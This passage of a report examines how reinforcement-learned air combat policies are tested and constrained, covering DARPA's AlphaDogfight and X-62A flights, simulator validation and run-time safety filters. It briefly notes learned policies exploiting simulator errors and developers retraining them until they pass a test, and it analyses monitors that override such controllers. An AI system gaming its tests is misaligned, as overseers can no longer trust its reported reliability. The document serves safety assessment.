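These figures don't give testers a correction factor for weapons, because testers can't convert a 35 to 60% increase in tracking error into a number of lost fights or wrong targets. Air combat researchers often have no live data. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained policies for fights between two pairs of simulated F-16s. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings and recognised tactics from their own training, such as mutual support. The researchers acknowledge that they did not validate these behaviours against real flight data, that the aircraft fought at a constant altitude, and that the policy may have overfitted to opponents that never adapted. Pilots can judge from a recording whether a tactic looks sensible,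 but they are unlikely to notice that the simulated aircraft loses slightly too little speed in a turn.

### Remedies and their limits

Using separate simulators for training and testing, as the Department of Defense already recommends, addresses the problem most directly. The walking robot shows how well this can work, since policies that almost never fell in the learned simulators fell every time outside them.

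The two simulators need to differ in substance. If a contractor and a government laboratory use the same wind-tunnel data and the same intelligence estimate of an enemy missile, an error in either source will appear in both simulators. As with an independent test set, testers must also limit what they tell the developers, who could otherwise retrain the policy until it passed in the government's simulator.

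**Randomised physics**, a form of domain randomisation, makes a policy less dependent on any single error in the simulator. If the aircraft's drag changes between training episodes, a trick that works at only one value of drag fails in most of them, so training tends to discard it. But randomisation can't add an effect the simulator lacks altogether, such as a wake. People also have to choose the ranges. A range that is too narrow may exclude the true value, and a very wide one may make the policy too cautious to fight well.

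Randomised physics can also help testers if they don't just average the results. Suppose the policy fails in 0.1% of fights if the control delay is below 50 milliseconds and in 10% if it is longer. If 5% of the simulated fights have the longer delay, the average failure rate is about 0.6%. But a drone with a delay of 60 milliseconds fails in 10% of its fights. Testers who report the failure rate at each delay can then measure the delay on the real drone to find which rate applies, which takes far fewer flights than measuring a rare failure.

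**Validation in the states the policy visits** addresses the missing data. Testers record every combination of speed, altitude and attitude that the policy reaches in simulation, and measure how far these are from the flights used to validate the simulator. The walking-robot project measured this kind of distance, and the measure distinguished the failed policies from the policy in the original developers' simulator, which had a ratio of only 1.9. Testers can then collect data in the states furthest from any validation flight, or exclude those states from the accreditation.

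Some of these states are dangerous to reach. A test pilot can deliberately stall an aircraft at high altitude, but not safely at 500 feet. The Department of Defense allows programs to validate a simulation part by part, along with the connections between the parts, so wind-tunnel and laboratory tests can fill some of the gaps. The distance between states can also be a poor guide, since an aircraft may fly normally at one speed and stall at a slightly lower one. Retraining may also send the policy into new states, so testers would have to repeat the comparison for each release.

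Testers can probably learn the most from a limited number of flights by flying where simulators disagree. Suppose one simulator predicts a 0.1% failure rate in slow fights at high altitude and another predicts 40%. If the second is right, the drone has only about an 8% chance of completing five such flights without a failure, so five flights can provide strong evidence about which simulator is wrong. They would reveal almost nothing in conditions where both predict 0.1%.

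When two simulators disagree about an engagement, testers should fly it with a safety pilot or plenty of altitude, because at least one simulator predicts trouble. They also need some flights in conditions chosen without regard to the simulators, because two simulators can agree by sharing an error, and flights chosen for disagreement would not expose it.

The four remedies complement each other, and a program with enough money should use them all. Even together, they are better at finding errors than at showing that none remain. The test agency can account for this when it decides which uses of the simulator to accredit. It could accept a simulator for finding faults, comparing two versions of a policy and choosing live flights, even if the simulated failure rate might be wrong by a factor of ten. It would need much stronger evidence to accept the simulator's results as proof that the drone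 fails only once in 1,000 engagements, and 30 clean flights are not enough if the policy was trained in the same simulator.

### Digital twins

The Pentagon wants to use simulation more and plans a large role for digital twins. A digital twin simulates one specific real system and exchanges updates with it. A drone's twin might take in data on engine wear and control delays after every flight. This could keep the simulated physics close to the real drone's, but it complicates validation. Each update produces a new version, and the flight data that went into the update can't also be used to validate it.

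In its December 2025 audit, GAO found that the department's test policies did not yet reflect these plans. They did not require testers to use digital twins in major programs or on the faster "middle tier" route, which together account for most spending on weapons. GAO also reviewed acquisition strategies and test plans for eight weapons programs across the three military departments, and found no consideration of using digital twins in testing to support repeated cycles of design and improvement.

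Air Force test officials told GAO that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Such delays could be especially harmful for a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, because testers need to examine the training simulator for errors that the policy may have exploited.

GAO based its standard on leading companies, which use digital twins to develop products faster. It examined policies and plans but did not measure any twin's accuracy. Its advice would give testers better tools sooner, but they would still have to find out whether a twin is accurate in the conditions where a learned policy operates.

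All 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open in March 2026. The department planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition policies by January 2028. Manual 5000.102 already requires test organisations to work with program managers on contracts that give the government access to simulations critical to operational testing. The simulator used to train the system might not count as critical if the testers use a separate one, so a program office should name the training simulator in the contract.

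## What the DARPA air combat programs tested and showed

Pope and colleagues built their simulated fighter pilot for a tournament that DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020. By September 2023, learned policies were flying a real F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. Search, an Air Force test pilot, wrote in 2025 that no other aircraft with fighter performance had fought live engagements autonomously. The tournament and the flights are therefore the main public case of a reinforcement-learned combat policy moving from simulation to a real aircraft.

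### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA planned its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program to build pilots' trust in combat automation, ending with flights in real aircraft. It first held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out, at lower risk, whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest.

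Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin, where Pope and colleagues worked. In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' programs fought opponents that APL had built. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A scripted opponent chose prepared responses based on the state of the fight. The most capable one had learned entirely by fighting earlier versions of itself. APL gave its opponents to the teams to train against, so a high score partly reflected training against those same opponents.

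The final, in August 2020, was a harder test because the teams also fought each other. They faced APL's opponents on the first day and played a round-robin on the second. The best four went into a knockout on the third day, with 20 fights per match from neutral starting positions. The winner then fought a human pilot.

### An agent made of four policies

Pope and colleagues' agent, the program that flew the aircraft, contained three policies that could each fly a fight alone and a fourth that chose among them.

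| Policy | What its rewards favoured | Starting positions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there | Half random, half with one aircraft already in the other's firing cone |
| Aggressive shooter | Shots from any direction, worth more at close range | One aircraft already in the other's firing cone |
| Conservative shooter | Shots from any direction, worth the same at any distance | One aircraft already in the other's firing cone |

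The team trained these three first and froze their weights. It then trained the fourth policy, the selector, which used the current state of the fight to pick, ten times a second, one of the three to fly the next five steps. If the three had gone on learning, their behaviour would have kept changing while the selector was being trained to choose among them.

Freezing the three flying policies also let the team reward them differently from the selector. Former pilots and other experts helped shape the policies' rewards around their ideas of good technique. The selector's reward was closer to the contest's damage score, but it also included a penalty for flying too low. Each policy had already learned to avoid the floor, but Pope and colleagues were concerned that the selector might learn to switch between them in a way that took the aircraft below it. Testers of any weapon built from separately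 trained parts have the same reason to test the parts together.

The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, the team added harder ones, including older versions of the agent and imitations of other teams' entries. After the agent had played each opponent 100 times, the training program gave it more fights against those it still did poorly against. It trained against thirty opponents in all, as well as against itself.

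Pope and colleagues compared 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each. The version they entered won 191, lost 57 and drew the rest. It never lost by breaking the altitude floor, but 300 fights without such a loss are consistent with a rate of up to 1%. A nearly identical version with one day less training lost that way three times.

The team built all three opponents in this comparison, and two of them were the shooter policies inside the agent. The team chose them because they resembled earlier versions of its competitors. In the final, the agent lost to Heron Systems' entry by 16 kills to 4. Results against the team's own opponents helped the team choose between versions of the agent, but they poorly predicted how it would do against the best outside opponent.

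### A 5–0 win and its conditions

Heron's agent then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Pope and colleagues report that the runner-up also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one team's method.

DeMay and colleagues concluded that agents could surpass human experts. Heron's agent won all five fights against Banger, which supports this conclusion for the simulated contest. By the zero-failure formula, however, five wins show with 95% confidence only that the agent would win at least 55% of such fights against that pilot. Banger also had little time to learn the agent's habits. The pilot lasted longest in the fifth fight, after turning hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft had been manoeuvring.

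The contest's rules suited the agent, which received the opponent's exact position. The pilot received it too, through a virtual reality headset, and so did not have to keep the opponent in sight under heavy acceleration or work out its range from an imperfect radar. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information made the contest unrealistic.

Heron's agent won mainly through accurate head-on gun attacks in the first moments of each fight. Such attacks risk a collision in a real aircraft, but the scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe did not penalize near misses. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the agents had not yet learned the safety rules that human pilots follow in training, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the jet. Banger used tactics like those pilots fly in real F-16s, and so may have kept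 to habits that protect a real aircraft while fighting an opponent that had no such habits.

The program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, qualified the result in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". He wanted an agent that could handle the dogfight while the pilot on board directed several other aircraft.

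### Clearing an uncertified agent to fly

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones next but went straight to a full-size fighter, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The fighter was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. Its flight controls include a separate space in which an agent sends commands as though to a simulated aircraft. A Lockheed Martin engineer called this a "sandbox for autonomy" in a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

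Over several days in December 2022, four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI) flew agents on the X-62A. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems the year before. Each flight included many short tests from different starting conditions, with simulated opponents and weapons.

Before an agent flew, its developers took it through the staged simulations described earlier. They also had to teach it not to overload the airframe, since the earlier simulations had no rule against this. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said agents moved to live flight only when simulations showed they were routinely safe. Search describes the process as involving months of planning with dozens of organisations, though one team from MIT and the Air Force flew a new type of neural network within six months.

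None of these steps certified the agent. Valpiani said in the same DARPA video that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems. The Air Force could not show that an agent would always fly safely, so it relied on older parts of the aircraft that would take control if the agent flew dangerously.

The Air Current describes the most important of these, a set of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors a long list of limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilots on board can also disconnect the agent. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said his team left the trips unchanged because it was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He said every test flight was rated "low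 risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance that intervenes abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes later flights on the same aircraft in which a smoother limiter supervised a human pilot.

### Changing the software between flights

Because the clearance did not depend on the agent, engineers could replace the agent without repeating the approval. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said its team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that engineers often reprogrammed the aircraft overnight and flew it the next morning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that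 they loaded some agents from laptops beside the aircraft and others after take-off.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This figure indicates how fast the team worked but not how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining a policy changes its weights without necessarily changing any code.

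Fast changes were valuable because the aircraft did not behave exactly as the simulators had predicted. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that the December flights had revealed some differences but no major problems. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company had to retrain its agent because it closed on the opponent too aggressively to take gun shots. If developers had needed to wait months for each new clearance, they would have corrected far fewer such faults.

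The same freedom limits what the 21 flights can prove. The X-62A carried several agents, and engineers kept changing them, as is normal in developmental testing. If one unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without a serious fault, they would show with 95% confidence that it was at least 87% reliable per flight. Because the agents varied, the flights do not support even that figure for any one of them.

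ACE also studied whether pilots trusted the agents. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical responses, so that researchers could look for signs of unease while an agent handled the dogfight. These measurements can show whether a pilot is free to concentrate on other work. But a pilot can be relaxed about an agent that is about to make a mistake, so designers need to compare pilots' trust with the agent's performance.

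### The dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for two weeks. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, then let the agents attack, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The Air Force says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in those engagements. In some fights the X-62A started at a disadvantage. Two pilots in its cockpit watched its systems and switched between agents to compare them.

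The Air Force did not say whether 1,200 miles per hour was one aircraft's speed or the speed at which the two were closing. If it was the closing speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and heading straight for each other would collide in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot hardly any time to notice and correct a mistake. At such moments, safety depended mostly on the automatic limits and on the agent following the rules.

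Those rules required the aircraft to stay within its permitted speeds, altitudes and loads, and to avoid the ground and the other aircraft. The agents also had to follow the training rules that Air Force pilots obey in mock combat, and rules about weapons engagement zones. Software on the X-62A, separate from the agent, enforced some of these limits.

DARPA and the Air Force published two main findings about safety. A speaker in DARPA's video said there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign, and Kohler reported that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Both are good signs, especially since the agents' predecessors had won in 2020 without any such rules.

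Neither finding gives a failure rate. The announcements omitted the number of engagements and how often the automatic trips had disconnected an agent. A pilot might never touch the switch because the agent flew well, or because the trips disconnected it first.

The public knows even less about who won. Hefron declined to give the results, citing classification. He told reporters that the fights were meant to show that the team could "safely test these AI agents in a safety-critical air combat environment". Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone in 2024 that the company's agent won almost every engagement. Supporting that claim would take thousands of fights, which could only have been run in a simulator.

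The test campaign therefore provides good public evidence that the Air Force can fly learned agents safely on this aircraft, but almost none about whether they are effective in combat. The trips and the pilots would have protected the X-62A equally well if the agent had lost every fight. An agent could also win most of its fights and still be too dangerous to fly without supervision.

The clearance is also hard to transfer to an aircraft with nobody on board. When a safety trip disconnects the agent on the X-62A, a trained pilot takes over. An uncrewed aircraft would need another system to take over, and someone would have to show that it worked in every situation the agent might leave it in.

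### What the flights did not test

Search names four things that the X-62A's flights did not include: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat.

The missing sensors affected almost everything the agents did. The other aircraft sent them its position and other data, which Search estimates may amount to fewer than 100 numbers. An aircraft's sensors may produce megabits of data every second, which software has to turn into an estimate of where the opponent is. A radar can give an ambiguous range or speed, a warning receiver can report a threat that doesn't exist, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that stands out poorly against the sky. An agent that flies very well when given the opponent's correct position might follow a false position just as readily.

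In a contested environment, a real enemy would not transmit its position and would interfere with sensors, communications and satellite navigation. Without GPS, an aircraft may have to rely on an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles per hour or more. After half an hour, its reported position could be wrong by about 2,400 feet. The firing cone in the AlphaDogfight contest was only about 70 feet wide at a range of 2,000 feet, so an agent that aimed with position reports that inaccurate would almost always miss.

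The F-16 pilots in the tests manoeuvred against the agents but also cooperated by sharing their data, starting from agreed positions and following the training rules. The campaign did not test the agents against an air force that had studied them and was trying to deceive them.

Dogfighting is also a narrow kind of mission. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) note in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that most air combat now takes place beyond visual range. There a pilot has to decide when to use the radar, when to launch a missile and when to leave, often with incomplete information and together with other aircraft. Turning well at close range does not show that a policy can do any of this. In the ACE flights nobody fired a weapon, and no agent had to tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

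DARPA chose dogfighting as a way to learn how to test AI in the air, and Gray said that people who saw the program as only about dogfights were missing the point. The omissions would be faults in an operational test, but the ACE campaign was research.

### From one research aircraft to many

Flights continued in 2024. Hatch and Kozaitis reported in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May. His flight showed that the Air Force trusted the safeguards enough to fly its civilian head, but it added little to the test evidence.

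In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. In April, the Test Pilot School finished a test series called HAVE HEAT, which addressed the first gap on Search's list. An AI agent used live data from the X-62A's infrared search and track pod to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. The agent locked on by itself, as an Air Force spokesman explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, whereas in the 2024 dogfights human operators had locked onto the targets while the agent flew.

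Lockheed Martin (2026) counted 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. If these were 27 successes in 27 independent attempts with the same software, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was at least 89%. Air & Space Forces Magazine did not report the number of attempts or how the company had trained the agent, so readers can't use its account to calculate a success rate or attribute the result to reinforcement learning. An intercept is also a simpler task than a dogfight, but the agent had to work from a real, noisy sensor, which the ACE agents had not done.

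The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a radar. It expects to finish the installation, ground tests and limited flights by the end of 2026, and to begin more demanding tests early in 2027.

Two other programs are meant to extend the work beyond a single aircraft. **Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR)** is DARPA's successor to ACE. According to Search in May 2025, AIR's researchers planned to study combat between several aircraft whose agents had incomplete and uncertain information. They also planned to study concept drift, in which conditions change until what an agent learned in training no longer holds. These problems are closer to those of combat beyond visual range and are much harder to test. With four aircraft in a fight, testers have to vary the teammates' behaviour as well as the opponents'.

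The Air Force's **VENOM** program supplies aircraft for this sort of work. In 2024 the Air Force was converting six F-16s, and the first arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that April. Unlike the X-62A, they are ordinary operational fighters with the usual radar, warning receivers and other sensors, and the plan was to build the agent's observations from those sensors. The aircraft are testbeds that can carry learned policies, and the Air Force does not intend to field them with one. Hefron told Breaking Defense in 2024 that VENOM and the X-62A would complement each other. A group of similar aircraft would let testers fly several agents together and compare how the same agent behaves on different airframes.

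Much of this research is preparation for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed fighters that would fly alongside crewed jets. The Air Force wants more than a thousand of them. One design, Anduril's YFQ-44A, has flown with an inert air-to-air missile, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The magazine describes a drone that can taxi, take off, patrol between set waypoints, return and land by itself once an operator assigns it a task, and that could also release weapons or act as a sensor for other aircraft.

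Engineers can program all of those flying tasks by hand, so the published flights do not show that the CCA fly learned policies. Officials have long described ACE as a source of technology for the CCA, and Shield AI has said it wants to supply their AI pilots. But a successful flight between waypoints is not evidence about a learned dogfighting policy. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs but has no separate assessment of the CCA that might have described their testing.

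Under Directive 3000.09, a CCA that chose its own targets would count as autonomous, however closely it followed the crewed jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses "semi-autonomous" differently, applying the term to CCAs because they manoeuvre on their own while taking direction from crewed fighters.

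## Limiting what the learned controller can do in operation

The Air Force was willing to fly unproven agents on the X-62A because other parts of the aircraft could disconnect them. This is run-time assurance, in which engineers leave the complex controller unproven and check a much simpler mechanism that overrides the controller before it breaks a set limit. The mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so it can work with a learned policy. But it has to measure whatever the limit concerns, which is easy for altitude and hard for the identity of a target.

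### Monitor, switching rule and backup controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common design, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, proposes a command. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit. A switching rule either passes the command on or gives control to a backup controller, which flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have usually checked in advance. The rule also determines when the primary controller gets control back. If that happens as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch rapidly between the two, so some designs keep the backup in charge until the aircraft meets a separate condition.

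The monitor has to step in while the backup can still keep the aircraft from breaking a limit. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore need to find the safe set, the states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. They can calculate this set beforehand for a simple system, but for an aircraft it is often easier to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during flight and switch to the backup when the simulated path comes too close to a limit.

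Engineers don't have to verify the run-time assurance mechanism again each time developers retrain the policy. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. A policy that triggered the backup every ten seconds might be safe, but it would be useless in combat. They also advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do, because it adds cost and parts that can fail.

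### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

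The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. On the F-16 the manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of them. The F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой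 предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s are due to get it too.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had warned that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out what pilots would consider needless, researchers in 1995 had them dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until the aircraft was less than 1.5 seconds from the point where a recovery would come too late.

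Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These gaps are acceptable with a pilot on board, because the pilot normally avoids the ground anyway. An uncrewed aircraft flown by a learned policy would need other protection in those conditions, and the policy might enter them more often than a pilot would.

### Control barrier functions

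A sudden 5 g pull-up is a good way to save an unconscious pilot, but in a dogfight it could cost the aircraft the fight. A control barrier function restricts the controller gradually instead. Engineers choose a function h of the aircraft's state x that is zero or positive if the aircraft is safe and negative if it is not. The safe set is every state for which

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

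dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall at all, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there. If the controller proposes a command that breaks the condition, the filter usually replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

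Suppose h is the aircraft's height above a floor, the controller commands vertical speed directly, and α is 0.1 per second. Then dh/dt is simply the vertical speed, and the aircraft may descend at up to 0.1 × h. That is 30 m/s at 300 m and 10 m/s at 100 m. If a learned policy commands a descent of 20 m/s at 300 m, the filter leaves the command alone. At 100 m the filter reduces the same command to 10 m/s. A policy that always demands the steepest possible descent from 300 m will follow

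h(t) = 300 × e^(−0.1t)

It reaches 100 m after 11 seconds and 30 m after 23 seconds, but never reaches the floor.

A larger α gives the policy more freedom but requires a harder pull-up later. An aircraft descending at the maximum permitted rate has to accelerate upwards at α²h, which is a gentle 3 m/s² at 300 m when α is 0.1. If α were 0.5, the filter would allow a descent of 150 m/s at that height, and the aircraft would then need 75 m/s², more than 7 g on top of the 1 g that holds it up. Engineers therefore need to know how hard the aircraft can pull up before they choose α.

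Real aircraft can't change their vertical speed instantly. The pilot or policy commands a pull, which changes the vertical speed, which then changes the height. If h is height alone, the command doesn't appear in dh/dt, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Engineers can solve this by subtracting the distance the aircraft needs to level off. If it can accelerate upwards at 20 m/s² and is descending at speed v, then

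h = height above the floor − v² / 40

An aircraft 100 m above the floor and descending at 80 m/s needs 160 m to level off, so h is −60. The aircraft is still above the floor but can no longer avoid dropping below it.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the measurements and of the aircraft model. In the simple example, if the altimeter reads 20 m too high, the aircraft can sink almost 20 m below the floor even though the filter is working as designed. Engineers can allow for errors and disturbances if they know how large these can get. To allow for downdraughts of up to 5 m/s, for instance, they would halve the descent rate that the policy may command at 100 m, but the guarantee would not cover stronger downdraughts.

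### The barrier flights on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter based on this theory, called Guardrails, in five flights on the X-62A in September 2024. As far as they know, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They tested limits on load factor (the g-force on the aircraft and pilot), altitude and horizontal position, both separately and together.

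Guardrails doesn't solve the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh at each step. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. Roughly speaking, h is the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. The backup contributes about 5% of the command when βh is 3, about 61% when βh is 0.5, and all of it at the limit. The team handled load factor more simply, by cutting off any command outside 0.2 to 4 g.

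At the 14 test points, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. They flew towards a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a virtual fence, in some tests approaching the fence while descending towards the floor. In one ten-minute test they repeatedly tried to break several limits. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the fence, and the pilots regained full control when they turned away. The load factor briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

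By the zero-failure formula, 14 successes in 14 independent trials would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 81%. But the case for Guardrails rests mainly on mathematics showing that the filter works for a simplified aircraft, and on flights testing whether a real F-16 was similar enough. The simplified aircraft is a single point, unaffected by wind, with its nose always pointing in its direction of flight. The flights suggest that this simplification was accurate enough for altitude and position in the conditions tested.

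Every flight had a human at the controls. Guardrails doesn't use the source of a command, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a fair test of the principle, and may be a harsher one than a policy trained to respect those limits. However, a learned policy can change its commands many times a second and may reach combinations of speed and attitude that no test pilot would try. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, but a dogfighting aircraft often isn't. The flights are therefore good evidence that such a filter can work on a fighter, but they don't show that it could contain a policy like those that flew the X-62A's earlier dogfights.

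### Putting a filter around a learned policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that a policy trained behind a filter can in the long run perform as well as the safety limits allow, even if the filter keeps changing its actions. Developers have worried that these changes would make the policy learn badly. The training method doesn't have to make any allowance for the filter, but developers then have to use the same filter in operation.

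The choice of filter matters more against an opponent, because an enemy who knows that an aircraft always levels off at a certain height can wait for it there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that trained for a competitive game with the filter they would later use, and so learned tactics that avoid needless overrides. If developers raised the aircraft's altitude floor after training, it would still be safe, but its tactics might no longer work, so testers should repeat the combat trials after such a change. The robots' filter was itself partly learned. One network assessed whether an action was safe, and another took over if the filter found no safe action. This gives up the main advantage of run-time assurance, because someone must now verify two more networks.

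A filter that is correct in theory may not make the system safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways to protect a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. A barrier filter on the policy's actions produced no measurable improvement. Giving the policy a worst-case estimate of the situation to respond to cut near midair collisions by 90%. Both methods used the same estimate, but the barrier checked only one step ahead and interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took the policy several steps. But the method that worked still lets the policy choose the actions, so testers again have to trust the policy.

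People can also set the wrong limits. The Department of Defense describes a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, conducted after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before flight testing began. The analysts found that the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate, and that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human might itself be unsafe. They identified 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

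Limits may also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary, separate backups may command different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, which could mean crossing the boundary to avoid the ground. That is sensible on a test range, but a boundary that separates an armed aircraft from a city may deserve a higher priority.

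### Proving properties of the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that the learned network obeys a rule. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every possible case rather than a sample. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a positive number or output zero. Once the verification program, called a solver, fixes which units are passing on their numbers, the network becomes a linear function. The solver can then check whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But 300 such units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90, so the solver must rule out most of them without examining each one.

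In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for networks of that size from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each of the 45 networks had 300 such units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances and speeds.

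Since 2021, tools such as α,β-CROWN have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only a narrow property, typically that the label on one particular image will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. That proof does not cover the next image. A solver also cannot prove that a network recognises tanks, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a photograph.

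A manoeuvring policy is a better candidate for proof, since its inputs may be only a few dozen numbers and engineers can write rules about them. But proving that the policy never commands a dive at low altitude doesn't show where the aircraft will be a minute later. To show that, engineers would have to analyse the network and the aircraft's physics together over many steps. Kapusta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that typically no formal theory guarantees how a modern learned model will behave.

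Formal verification is currently more useful for the monitor and switching rule than for the learned controller. Engineers can divide the proof into parts. They might prove that the recovery manoeuvre clears the ground if the measured altitude is accurate to within 20 m, and separately show that the navigation system is that accurate.

### Which targeting limits a monitor can check

Most run-time filters keep a vehicle from crashing, but they can also protect its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes checks on whether a command would take a car into a restricted region or leave it unable to finish its task. A weapon could have a geographic boundary, a time after which it may not attack, and an interlock that blocks release unless every condition holds. These checks could meet much of Directive 3000.09's requirement that the design keep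 an attack within the time and area the commander intends. They could also keep the weapon away from hospitals and other protected places whose coordinates are known.

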